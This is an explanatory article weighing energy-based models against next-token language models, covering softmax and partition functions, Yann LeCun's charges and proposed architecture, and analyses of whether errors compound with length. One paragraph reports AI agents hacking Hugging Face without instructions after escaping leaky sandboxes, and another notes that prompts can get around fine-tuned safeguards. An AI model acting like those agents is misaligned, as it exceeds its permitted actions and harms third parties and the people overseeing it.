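# Energy-based models as an alternative to autoregressive language models: the case against next-token prediction and the evidence so far

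## What are autoregressive models and energy-based models?

An autoregressive language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it takes in everything written so far, computes a probability for every possible next piece, draws one and adds it to the end. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. An energy-based model instead gives a question and a complete candidate answer a single number, the energy, which is low when the two fit together and high when they do not. To answer a question with such a model, a program searches for an answer with low energy. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that machines that reason and plan should work this way. The two designs are more alike mathematically than this description suggests.

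### One token at a time

Before a language model processes any text, a separate program splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Current models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more. The model is a neural network, nearly always a transformer, which lets each position in the text use information from all the earlier ones. At each step, the model outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary.

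These scores can be any number, positive or negative, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax converts them by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the text so far is "The train leaves at", and the vocabulary holds only three tokens: "noon" with a score of 2, "six" with 1 and "dawn" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding ten to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

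The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it. Write x for the prompt and y for a reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

If "noon" has a probability of 0.67 and "sharp" has a probability of 0.1 after "noon", then "noon sharp" has a probability of 0.067. The chain rule holds exactly for every probability distribution over texts, so writing a distribution in this form loses nothing in principle. However, a network must learn each factor from only the preceding text. A special token marks the end of a text, so the model also assigns a probability to stopping.

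Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, name two practical advantages of autoregressive models. Training runs in parallel, because the training text already exists and a transformer can make all its next-token predictions for a passage in one pass. Sampling is exact, because drawing a token, appending it and repeating until the end token appears gives a true sample from the model's distribution. Energy-based models do not have these advantages in general.

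### One number for a whole answer

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) is the standard account of energy-based models. An energy function E(x, y) takes a known input x, such as a photograph or a question, and a possible output y, such as a label or a sentence, and returns one number. Inference, the step that produces an answer, is a search for the y that makes E(x, y) smallest.

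How hard the search is depends on what y can be. If y is one of six labels for a photograph, a program computes six energies and takes the lowest. But the tutorial also covers handwriting recognition, where y can be any English sentence, and image restoration, where y can be any picture, and these have too many candidates to list. When y varies continuously and the energy is smooth, the usual way to minimise the energy is gradient descent: compute the slope of the energy with respect to the candidate answer, move the candidate a small step downhill, and repeat. This can stop in a local minimum, an answer that is better than all its neighbours but not the best one. Text is harder still, because no small step leads from "noon" to "six". Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that discrete answers require combinatorial search or some other approximation.

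Energies come in arbitrary units. An energy of 3 has no meaning by itself, only in comparison with the energies of other answers to the same question. For many purposes that is enough. A robot that must steer left or right needs the correct action to have the lowest energy, and it makes no difference how far above it the wrong ones lie. Comparison stops being enough when a person wants to know how confident the system is, or when an engineer wants to combine two systems trained separately, because a 3 from one may correspond to a 40 from the other. LeCun and colleagues hold that the only consistent cure is to turn the energies into probabilities, and the usual formula for doing so comes from statistical physics:

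p(y|x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E(x, y′)) over every possible answer y′.

This is the Boltzmann distribution, also called the Gibbs distribution, and Z is the partition function. The general version multiplies the energy by a constant that acts as an inverse temperature, and a larger constant concentrates more probability on the answers with the lowest energy. The softmax is the same formula with the score equal to the negative of the energy, so a softmax over next tokens is a Boltzmann distribution in which each answer is a single token.

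Converting energies into probabilities is optional, which is much of the approach's appeal for LeCun and colleagues. Some usable energy functions cannot be converted, because the sum over infinitely many possible answers can be infinite. Others can be converted, but the application may not justify the computation required. However, without the conversion, one cannot calculate the probability a model gives to unseen text, which is the usual way to evaluate a language model. And if the model was trained on a criterion other than likelihood, the difference between two energies does not measure how much more probable one answer is than the other.

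### From magnets to the 2006 tutorial

Neural network research took the idea of energy from physics. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network of units that are each either on or off, with a connection of some strength between each pair. At random moments, a unit adds up the signals from the others and switches on if the total passes a threshold, or off if it does not. Hopfield defined an energy for the state of the whole network, using the mathematics of the Ising model of magnets, and showed that every switch lowers this energy when connections have the same strength in both directions. He could set the connection strengths so that chosen patterns were at low points of the energy. A network that starts from a damaged pattern then settles into the nearest stored one, so it works as a memory that can recall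 a whole pattern from part of it.

Hopfield's simulations produced unintended low points in the energy, a problem that matters for later models. With 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of random starts ended in a stored pattern, but around 10% settled in stable states with no obvious meaning. Recall also broke down once the number of patterns passed about 15% of the number of units.

Settling into the nearest energy minimum works for recalling a memory, but not for a problem with one best solution, which may lie in a different minimum. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) addresses such problems by treating the energy of a state as the extent to which it violates a problem's constraints. The network's units switch probabilistically, so the state sometimes moves to a higher energy and can escape a poor minimum. A temperature controls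 how often this happens, and a good search starts at a high temperature and lowers it. If the network is left to run at a fixed temperature, it visits each state with the probability given by the Boltzmann distribution. An experimenter can also fix some units to represent an input and let the rest settle into a low-energy completion, so the model already has an input x and an output y.

Ackley and colleagues derived a rule that let such a machine learn its connections from examples, but the machine had to settle again for each measurement, and they called the procedure very slow. Later versions removed some of the connections to speed it up. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) recounts how Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues stacked such machines in layers in 2006 to give deep networks a better starting point for training. Hopfield and Hinton shared the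 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

The tutorial, also from 2006, generalized the idea beyond any particular network. Any function that returns one number, including a deep neural network, can serve as the energy, and probabilities are a special case that designers can choose to use. LeCun's later proposals, the joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), build on this view and predict a learned summary of missing or future data.

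### The cost of the partition function

In their slides for the tutorial, LeCun and colleagues describe the obstacle to computing Z as "too many bad answers". A program must add up a term for every answer the model could conceivably give, and nearly all of those answers are nonsense.

For a vocabulary of V tokens and texts of length T, an autoregressive model normalises T times over V options, which means summing V × T terms. An energy-based model that scores whole texts normalises once, over V^T options. With 50,000 tokens and a text of only 20 tokens, that is one million terms against roughly 10^94. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares the two to paying the same debt in small instalments or in a single impossible sum. The comparison is apt because the softmax also has a partition function, but with only V terms.

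The V^T figure is a worst case, and LeCun and colleagues describe partition functions that range from trivial to intractable. If the energy of a text is a sum of terms that each link only neighbouring tokens, a standard algorithm can find the exact Z with little computation by moving along the text and reusing partial sums. A commercial bank-cheque reader described in the tutorial used a related method, with a graph of possible readings and fully probabilistic training. But an energy limited to neighbouring tokens misses most of what would make a whole-text score useful, such as whether the last paragraph contradicts the first. Once distant tokens interact freely, this algorithm no longer works, leaving only sampling or approximation.

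Picking an answer doesn't require Z, because Z is the same for every candidate reply to a given prompt and cancels in any comparison. Maximum-likelihood training and reporting a probability do require Z, or some way around it. Even without Z, a program that minimises energy over texts still has to search V^T candidates and find a good one without evaluating most of the others.

### A two-token example

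A toy language has two tokens, A and B, and every text in it is two tokens long. The energy of a text is the sum of two terms, one for each token. The first token's term is 0 for A and 1 for B. If the first token is A, the second token's term is 3 for either token. If the first token is B, the second token's term is 0 for A and 3 for B.

| Text | First cost | Second cost | Energy E | exp(−E) | Probability |
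|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| AB | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| BA | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.76 |
| BB | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

The exponentials add up to Z ≈ 0.486, and dividing each one by Z gives the last column. BA has the lowest energy and about three quarters of the probability. A program that picked the first token with the lowest energy would choose A, and the lowest energy it could then reach is 3.

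If the same costs, with their signs reversed, go through a softmax at each step, the first token is A with probability 0.73, and BA as a whole gets only 0.26. The difference comes entirely from normalising twice over single tokens instead of once over whole texts. A next-token model could still match the table exactly, because training can find different scores that make it open with B about 80% of the time. Blondel and colleagues prove that such scores always exist. The example shows that a first-step score has to carry information about what comes later.

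At this size, both methods take the same amount of computation, because two softmaxes over two tokens have four terms in total, as does one sum over four texts. At length ten, the softmaxes would have 20 terms in total and the sum would have 1,024.

People also like working with energies because they can add a new requirement without retraining the model. Suppose the text in the example should now end in B, so we add a penalty of 5 to any text that ends in A. The energies become AA 8, AB 3, BA 6 and BB 4, and the best text is now AB. A rule about the last token has changed the best first token. Dai and Du describe this as composition. For instance, a model of plausible robot movements can be added to one energy for the destination and another for the obstacles. However, separately trained energies share no common scale, so someone has to choose how much weight each one gets, and the combined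 energy landscape is often harder to search than its parts.

### Scoring and computing

"Energy-based" can describe a way of scoring, in which a function gives a single number to a whole answer, or a way of computing, in which a program improves an answer step by step so that its energy falls. A method can use one without the other.

A language model can assign an energy to a text without minimising energy to write one. The negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a text is an energy, but the model writes its answer in one pass from left to right and minimises nothing. The reward models that companies use to train chatbots also score complete replies, with higher rewards corresponding to lower energies, but another model still writes those replies token by token. Miranda adds the example of the proof checker Lean, which accepts or rejects a whole mathematical proof and so behaves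 like a hand-built energy of zero or infinity. That energy is very reliable, but it has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

A model can also refine its answer step by step without having an energy function. A deep equilibrium model applies the same network layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. Dai and Du point out that this is usually not energy minimisation, despite the resemblance, because an arbitrary layer does not compute the slope of any single function. The output it settles on therefore need not be the minimum of anything, and the model has no score for comparing answers.

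Defined broadly enough, the term "energy-based model" covers almost every model. Dai and Du show that ordinary regression minimises an energy, the squared distance from the network's own output, and that one evaluation of the network finds the minimum. They also note that an attention layer, the central component of a transformer, performs exactly one step of minimisation on a modern version of Hopfield's energy. So if an energy-based model beats a language model on some task, its being energy-based does not explain why. The gain could come from judging whole answers or from taking more steps on each one, and a fair test has to vary these separately.

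## What do critics say is wrong with language models?

LeCun has made most of the criticisms of autoregressive language models, several of them well before he had a company to promote. He was still Meta's chief AI scientist when he published his position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), and when he lectured at Harvard in March 2024. His slides for that lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), put the case most bluntly.

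Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, after about 12 years, to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs). Smith (2025) reported fundraising talks that would value the company at roughly $3.5 billion before its launch. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at that valuation, according to Robo Rhythms' *Yann LeCun Raised $1B Saying the AI Industry Got It Wrong*. Alex LeBrun is the chief executive and LeCun the executive chairman. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun told a Paris conference in July 2026 that he left because Meta had turned in 2025 to catching up on language models, and because the customers he had in mind, such as power plants and drug manufacturers, were not Meta's.

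LeCun also chairs the technical research board of Logical Intelligence, a company that builds energy-based reasoning models. Its founder, Eve Bodnia, and its adviser Boris Hanin make a similar case in Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) and do not mention LeCun's role. LeCun and Logical Intelligence therefore have a financial interest in this debate, as do the companies that sell language models. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues make a more academic case in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), comparing today's architectures with three features, or "facets", of slow human thinking.

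Between them these critics make seven charges. Five concern inference, one is mainly about training, and one is about data.

### Charges about how a model produces an answer

**Errors compound with length.** In the Harvard slides, LeCun called autoregressive language models "doomed". He let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is correct 0.004% of the time. He said the problem could not be fixed "without a major redesign".

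The formula assumes that every token has the same risk of error, whatever came before it, and that no later token can repair a mistake. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that by a New York University seminar in September 2025, LeCun had added "assuming independence of errors" to the slide. The next section tests that assumption. Logical Intelligence makes a milder claim, that long chains of reasoning usually get worse with length unless developers use extra training and search. The proposed remedy is to score the whole answer, so that a mistake in the middle raises the energy of the entire text and the search can go back and change it.

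**Every token gets the same amount of computation.** A transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, so it does as much arithmetic for the "is" in "the answer is 7" as for the "7". LeCun objected to this in 2024 and again at ETH Zurich in June 2026, in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), where he argued that searching for an output is "intrinsically more powerful computationally" than one pass through a network. A language model can spend more computation on a harder question by writing a chain of thought, but LeCun argues that this tricks the model into generating more tokens and is not how people reason.

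Gladstone and colleagues make a narrower criticism. Their first facet is the ability to vary effort, and a footnote explains that they mean effort on each prediction. A reasoning model can vary its total computation by using ten tokens on an easy problem and ten thousand on a hard one, but the computation per token stays fixed. They propose letting the model take as many steps of energy minimisation as a prediction needs.

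**An autoregressive model can't change a token it has already written.** Suppose a model makes a mistake in line 3 of a proof and runs into a contradiction in line 40. It can write a correction in line 41, but line 3 remains in the text it reads before every later token. Logical Intelligence points out that revising an early step usually means regenerating most of what follows. A model that writes from left to right also has no natural way to start from a required conclusion and fill in the steps. The company's own model, Kona, produces a complete draft of the reasoning at once, then uses the energy to find and change inconsistent parts.

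Another of the three facets is verification. An ordinary transformer does not estimate how good its prediction is, whereas an energy-based model does so at every step, and a program can use that estimate to decide when to stop or which of several attempts to keep. Gladstone and colleagues argue that checking an answer is easier to learn than producing one. A network that has learned to solve small mazes may fail on large ones, but one that has learned to check whether a path is valid is more likely to work on large mazes too. This argument also supports the separate verifiers that developers already attach to language models. The argument for building the verifier into the model is that a separate generator tends to find bad answers that the verifier accepts.

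**The model does not plan toward a goal.** In the 2022 paper, LeCun argued that language models cannot search for the best course of action because they have no internal variables that represent alternative interpretations or actions. He also called giving them a goal on the fly "essentially impossible". The Harvard slides compare language models, at best, to Wernicke's and Broca's areas, the brain's language regions, and imply that they lack a prefrontal cortex. LeCun has since extended the criticism to AI agents. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says that almost no agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. He proposes a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action, and a search for the actions with the best predicted result.

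**Critics say words are the wrong medium for reasoning.** "We don't reason in token space," LeCun told the audience in Zurich. Logical Intelligence objects on engineering grounds that a chain of thought is a sequence of discrete tokens, so gradient descent cannot make small changes to it, as in the earlier example of "noon" and "six". Kona therefore works on continuous vectors, where small edits are possible.

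LeCun was more cautious in 2022. He granted that high-level decisions, such as whether a car turns left or right at a fork, are discrete by nature, and that a planner may need tree search or other methods without gradients. He hoped that training could find representations that make such choices smooth, but left open whether this kind of reasoning covers all the reasoning people do. On uncertainty, their remaining facet, Gladstone and colleagues argue that standard models give poor estimates for continuous data such as images, but they accept that token probabilities can be adequate for text.

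### Charges about training and data

**Language models cannot be made factual or controllable.** The only argument for this claim on the Harvard slide is the (1 − e)^n formula. By 2026 LeCun was making a different argument. Developers make a language model safe by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of good behaviour, but he argued that some prompt will always get around the fine-tuning. He said an "objective-driven" system would instead minimise guardrail costs every time it acts, and concluded that nobody could jailbreak it.

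That conclusion is too strong. In Zurich an audience member asked how an engineer would express "don't bump into the wall" to a system that represents the world in learned vectors. LeCun replied that the engineer would train a small extra network for each constraint, from very few examples. The guardrail is then a learned function with errors, and a search that minimizes it will tend to find the places where its value is wrongly low. The guarantee also depends on the world model correctly predicting what will happen.

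LeCun's own account of a recent failure of AI agents also fits poorly with this charge. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents, and says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, the instructions and containment were at fault, and any optimiser, energy-based or not, would need good instructions and containment.

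Logical Intelligence also criticizes the training objective, arguing that standard pretraining rewards a good next token, not a correct chain of reasoning. This is only partly right. Pretraining already scores whole texts, because by the chain rule the next-token losses over a text add up to the negative logarithm of the whole text's probability. But it scores them by how likely they are, not by whether they are correct. An energy-based model that learned to fit the same text would have the same weakness, and reinforcement learning on checked answers reduces it in autoregressive models.

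**Text leaves out much of the physical world.** The 2022 paper argues that much of common sense appears in no text, because people get it from contact with the world, so a model trained on text will understand the world only shallowly. LeCun has since supported the point by comparing a language model's training text with the visual input of a four-year-old. In 2024 he put the text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes and the visual input at 1.1 × 10¹⁵, about 50 times as much. Later, in Zurich, he gave about 10¹⁴ bytes for each, because training sets had grown roughly fivefold and he had cut his estimate for each optic nerve fibre from ten bytes per second to one. He drew the same conclusion from both comparisons, so it can't have depended much on the ratio.

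LeCun anticipates the objection that video is far more repetitive than text. He answers that self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, needs repetition to find any structure. The stronger reply is that people can train autoregressive models on video too. LeCun objects to the training objective, because a text model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans slowly around a lecture hall, no model can predict the faces that will come into view, and a model trained to do so uses capacity on details it cannot know. His alternative, JEPA, predicts a learned summary that leaves out such details.

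In October 2026, LeCun and his collaborator Randall Balestriero published a study that took the data argument further. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026), they claim that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

### Which charges concern autoregression

| Charge | Mainly concerns | Does it follow from writing one token at a time? |
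|---|---|---|
| Errors compound | Inference | Only if errors are independent and permanent |
| Same computation per token | Inference | No |
| Tokens stay once written | Inference | Yes |
| No planning toward a goal | Inference | No |
| Discrete language | Inference | No |
| Not factual or controllable | Training objective, and the lack of checks at inference | No |
| No physical world | Data, and the training objective for video | No |

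Gladstone and colleagues built an autoregressive text model that predicts each token from the ones before it and also runs several steps of energy minimisation on each prediction. This is the clearest evidence that fixed computation is a property of the standard transformer, and that a developer could remove it without giving up next-token prediction. Likewise, a model can predict continuous vectors one after another, and an energy function can score ordinary discrete text.

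The criticism about planning is less clear-cut. A model that writes from left to right can in principle plan what it will say before it writes the first word, and the two-token example in the previous section showed that a good first-step score has to reflect what comes later. Only experiments can show whether trained models do this.

### What LeCun would build instead

The architecture in LeCun's 2022 paper has six modules:

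- A perception module turns sensor data into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- A world model predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action.
- A cost module gives any state one number, the energy, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of discomfort.
- An actor proposes sequences of actions.
- A short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- A configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

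None of the six is a language model. All are differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change in an action would change the final cost.

The cost C(s) is the sum of an intrinsic cost IC(s) and a critic TC(s). The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and covers things like damage, low battery or the pain of nearby people. LeCun wants it fixed so that the agent cannot drift toward bad behaviour as it learns. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent does not have to simulate far ahead. Both are weighted sums of smaller terms, and the configurator changes the weights to switch the agent from one subgoal to the next. In later talks LeCun describes the cost as a task objective plus guardrails.

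To act, the agent estimates the current state, proposes a sequence of actions, and uses the world model to predict the state after each one. It adds up the costs of the predicted states and adjusts the actions to lower the total, using gradient descent if the cost is smooth and search otherwise. Suppose a robot is three metres from its charger, with a wet patch on the direct path. The cost of a state is its distance to the charger in metres, plus 10 if it is on the wet patch. The direct route passes through states at 2, 1 and 0 metres, one of them wet, for a total cost of 13. A detour through states at 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres has a total cost of 6, so the robot chooses it. The robot carries out only the first step or two, then observes its state again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version learns the world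 model and parts of the cost from data.

This kind of deliberate planning, which LeCun calls Mode-2, takes a lot of computation, and the agent can do it for only one task at a time. So the agent can train a simple network to imitate the plans that Mode-2 finds, then act directly from that network. LeCun calls this Mode-1, and compares Mode-1 and Mode-2 to Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking.

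The world model computes s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]) and feeds each predicted state back in to get the next. It is therefore autoregressive over states, as a language model is over tokens, and its errors can build up too. The agent limits this build-up by observing the real world after each action, which corrects the state it plans from. A language-model agent also gets corrections from outside when it runs a program and reads the output. LeCun's world model also uses states that are abstract summaries, which he expects to stay accurate for longer than detailed simulations, much as engineers simulate airflow without tracking individual molecules.

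In 2022, LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposed architecture because he could not specify how it would choose subgoals. In Zurich, he described hierarchical planning as still unsolved. This is planning at several levels, as a trip from New York to Paris requires, from catching a flight down to walking to the lift.

He sees a supporting role for language models. In an interview in *AI for the Real World* with Gamble, an investor in AMI Labs, he predicts that language will serve as "an interface to a system that thinks". Logical Intelligence divides the work similarly, using language models to translate to and from ordinary language and coordinate the parts, and an energy-based model to do the reasoning.

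### How the position has moved

The 2024 Harvard slides list language models as good for writing assistance, first drafts, stylistic polishing and help with code. The slides list them as not good for giving factual and consistent answers, providing recent information, behaving properly, "reasoning, planning, math", or using tools such as search engines and calculators.

Mathematics has since become an example of what language models do well. In 2026 LeCun told Gamble that they work very well for coding and mathematics, because reasoning in those fields is more or less symbol manipulation. In Zurich he listed theorem proving with chess as things that are hard for people but turn out to be not so hard for computers. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026, five months after the Zurich talk, the Anthropic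 mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis written with the language model Claude. The article also reported that two leading organisations for the proof checker Lean had confirmed the proof.

His explanation is reasonable, but mathematics was just as symbolic in 2024, when he counted it among the models' weaknesses. The concession also weakens his other charges. Compounding errors, fixed computation per token, tokens that cannot be revised and the discreteness of language should do the most damage in a long proof. If language models can produce such proofs anyway, these problems may still make them inefficient, but they do not set a general limit on what the models can reason about.

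He has changed his position on other points too. Hallucination was first on the 2024 list, but in Zurich he said language models are useful mainly because they accumulate declarative knowledge. Tool use was also on the list, and he now complains that agents use their tools without foreseeing the consequences. In the Harvard slides he advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, the method behind today's reasoning models. He repeated the advice in Zurich but partly took it back, saying "I don't really mean abandon." He wants to use it as little as possible. He also made his case there without the (1 − e)^n formula.

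Three criticisms have barely changed: language models do not plan in everyday situations, do not understand the physical world, and cannot be made safe by fine-tuning. Critics now rely mostly on the second. French Tech Journal reports that at the Paris conference in July 2026, LeCun granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless" on real signals such as video and industrial sensor data.

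In Seoul in October 2025, he predicted that language models would be obsolete within five years, according to The Financial News (2025). At Brown the following April, he was more modest about their replacement, saying that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

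## Do errors pile up as a language model writes?

Errors pile up under some conditions, which theorists can now state fairly exactly. LeCun's (1 − e)^n formula describes an extreme case, in which a model makes errors at a fixed rate and never recovers. How far real models depart from this case depends on the task, their training, and whether anything checks their output.

### What the formula assumes

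In LeCun's formula, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, where e is the risk that any one token takes the text out of the set of correct answers. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, restates this as a half-life, with the chance of a correct answer halving about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and every 700 tokens at 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, to get a 10,000-token answer right half the time, a model can make only about one such error per 14,000 tokens.

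LeCun's conclusion doesn't depend on a particular value of e. In his original thread, quoted on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can make e smaller but denied that it can remove the problem. His conclusion does assume that errors occur independently and that a text never returns once it has left the set of correct answers. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called independence "a very strong assumption", but he has said much less about recovery.

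His slide illustrates the recovery assumption with a tree of all possible token sequences that contains a smaller tree of correct ones. A sequence that leaves the smaller tree can't re-enter it, because tokens stay once written. But a model might reply, "17 × 24 is 398. No, that's wrong, it is 408." If we accept this reply as correct, the sequence never left the smaller tree, and e counts only the mistakes that the model will fail to fix. That e is smaller than the rate of visible mistakes, and we can't assume that it is constant. If we reject the reply, e does match the rate of visible mistakes, but then the formula predicts whether a reply is free of even corrected mistakes, which few users care about.

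The share of answers without errors also depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose that over many 100-token answers, 1% of tokens are wrong. If the errors fall independently, 37% of the answers contain none. If they all fall in the same few answers, so that one answer in a hundred is entirely wrong, 99% contain none. Language models probably lie somewhere in between. A model that opens an essay by naming the wrong author will also get the birthplace and the other books wrong, but those later errors don't increase the number of wrong essays. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats independence as an upper bound on success, on the grounds that one error makes the next more likely. For a fixed average error rate, that makes independence a lower bound.

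That paper also illustrates how hard the formula is to test. With an assumed error rate of 5% per move, the formula predicts about 60% success on a block-stacking puzzle of ten moves, but the model reached 75%. The paper attributes this to a lower true error rate on this puzzle, and a rate of 2.8% would fit. But for any single success rate, some value of e will fit, so only results at several lengths can show whether the decline is exponential.

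### What recovery changes

Suppose a model can be on track or off track. At each step it goes off track with probability e, and if it is off track it gets back with probability r. In the long run, moves in the two directions balance, so the share of time on track is r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, however long the text gets. The exact probability of being on track after n steps is

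r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − e − r)^n

The formula reduces to LeCun's when r is zero. Here is the chance of being on track with e = 0.01 throughout:

| Steps | No recovery | r = 0.01 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 95% |

Even a model that is no more likely to recover from an error than to make one levels off at a 50% chance of being correct. Miranda proposes this chain as an alternative to LeCun's formula and suggests fitting both to the success rates of language models that work with a strict checker such as Lean. His post describes this test but reports no results.

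The best-known reply to LeCun makes the same point without the algebra. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argues that "inner monologue", an early name for chain of thought, already refutes him. A model can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and finish with the right one, so its chance of being wrong rises and then falls. This shows that errors needn't accumulate steadily, but it doesn't show that r is large, and r must vary a lot between tasks.

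A chess game described in the same discussion was a clear case of low r. One participant had GPT-4 play against the chess program Stockfish. It played legal and decent moves deep into the game, then suggested three illegal moves because it had lost track of where the king and rooks stood. A language model that reads only a list of moves has to reconstruct the board from it each time, and the list contains no sign that a reconstruction is wrong. GPT-4 lasted much longer than GPT-3.5, so its e was lower, but the game ended in much the same way.

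Some tasks also leave no room for recovery, because one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives two examples. A model that fills in 60 missing pieces of a proof, each correctly with probability 0.99, completes the proof a little over half the time. A model that reviews a correct 60-step proof and wrongly rejects one step in a thousand passes the whole proof 94% of the time. The per-step probabilities multiply in both cases, but the second model's tenfold lower error rate makes it nearly reliable.

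### Checking each step

A system can raise r by checking each step and retrying the ones that fail. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) bound the reliability of this method in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* The system makes up to R attempts at each step and keeps the first one that passes. If the checker rejects an attempt with probability ρ, and an accepted step is wrong with probability α, then all N steps are correct with probability at least [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

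In their worked example, a task has 100 steps, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and one in 5,000 accepted steps is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system finishes correctly more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. Under LeCun's formula, a model that gets half its steps wrong would have almost no chance of finishing all 100 correctly.

More retries drive ρ^R towards zero but don't change α. The exponential decay therefore returns with α in place of e, and a longer task needs a better checker. To guarantee 95% reliability over 100 steps, fewer than about one in 2,000 accepted steps can be wrong. A proof checker such as Lean can meet that standard, at least when checking whether each step follows, but a second language model that reads the first one's work may not.

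Liu and colleagues point out that their experiments do not test this bound directly, but the results show a drawback of restarting from scratch. They gave eight reasoning models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and counted an attempt as successful only if both answers were right. On a single attempt, the models averaged 8.2%. With the largest number of attempts, 128 for most models, at least one attempt succeeded for 33.3% of the pairs. One run may solve only the first problem and another only the second, and a system that discards each failed run whole loses both correct answers.

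### Which tokens carry the risk

So far every token has had the same chance of going wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, replace the single rate with two. A few key tokens, such as a factual claim or a "not", depend on distant context and fail at a rate e_key. The rest follow from grammar and the words nearby and fail at a much lower rate e_non. With k key tokens out of n, the chance of a correct text is about

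(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key in this sense. If e_key is 1% and other errors are negligible, a 1,000-token text with 90 key tokens is correct 40% of the time. LeCun's formula, which applies the 1% error rate to all 1,000 tokens, gives 0.004%.

That is still exponential decay, only slower. Avoiding it requires k to grow more slowly than n, as Arbuzov and colleagues propose. If k grows with the square root of n, the 1,000-token text has about 32 key tokens and is right 73% of the time. If k stops growing, because even a book depends on a limited number of decisions, reliability stops falling with length. But the 9% figure is a share, and if that share is stable, k grows in proportion to n. The figure supports the claim that few tokens matter, but not the claim that their number levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues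 acknowledge that their evidence comes from other studies, and that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that errors do pile up. It counts a model's text as acceptable if its distance from a reference answer stays within a tolerance. If each token has at least a probability ε of breaking the tolerance by itself, the chance that a text of L tokens is acceptable is at most e^(−εL) (where e ≈ 2.718), and earlier errors can lower it further. The tolerance makes this better than the bare formula because a synonym or a reworded sentence doesn't count as an error.

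The proof assumes what Majumdar calls monotonicity, meaning that adding tokens never brings two texts closer together. This assumption rules out self-correction. It also fits badly with one of his own measures of distance, the number of tests a program fails. A program that defines a helper function ten lines later than the reference does will fail more tests until it defines the function.

His more useful result concerns how errors spread. In code, most tokens depend on others nearby, so a mistake affects the code around it and a checker can find it close to where it happened. In a poem, rhyme and tone connect distant lines, so a checker given only the first half can't determine whether a word will suit the ending. Majumdar concludes that checking slows the decay for code but does little for creative writing. If he is right, the success of language models at programming is weaker evidence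 about long texts in general than it seems.

### Trained on human text, run on its own

The formula treats e as given, but there is reason to expect it to rise as a text gets longer. During training, a language model predicts each token from text that a person wrote, while in use it predicts each token from text it wrote itself, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

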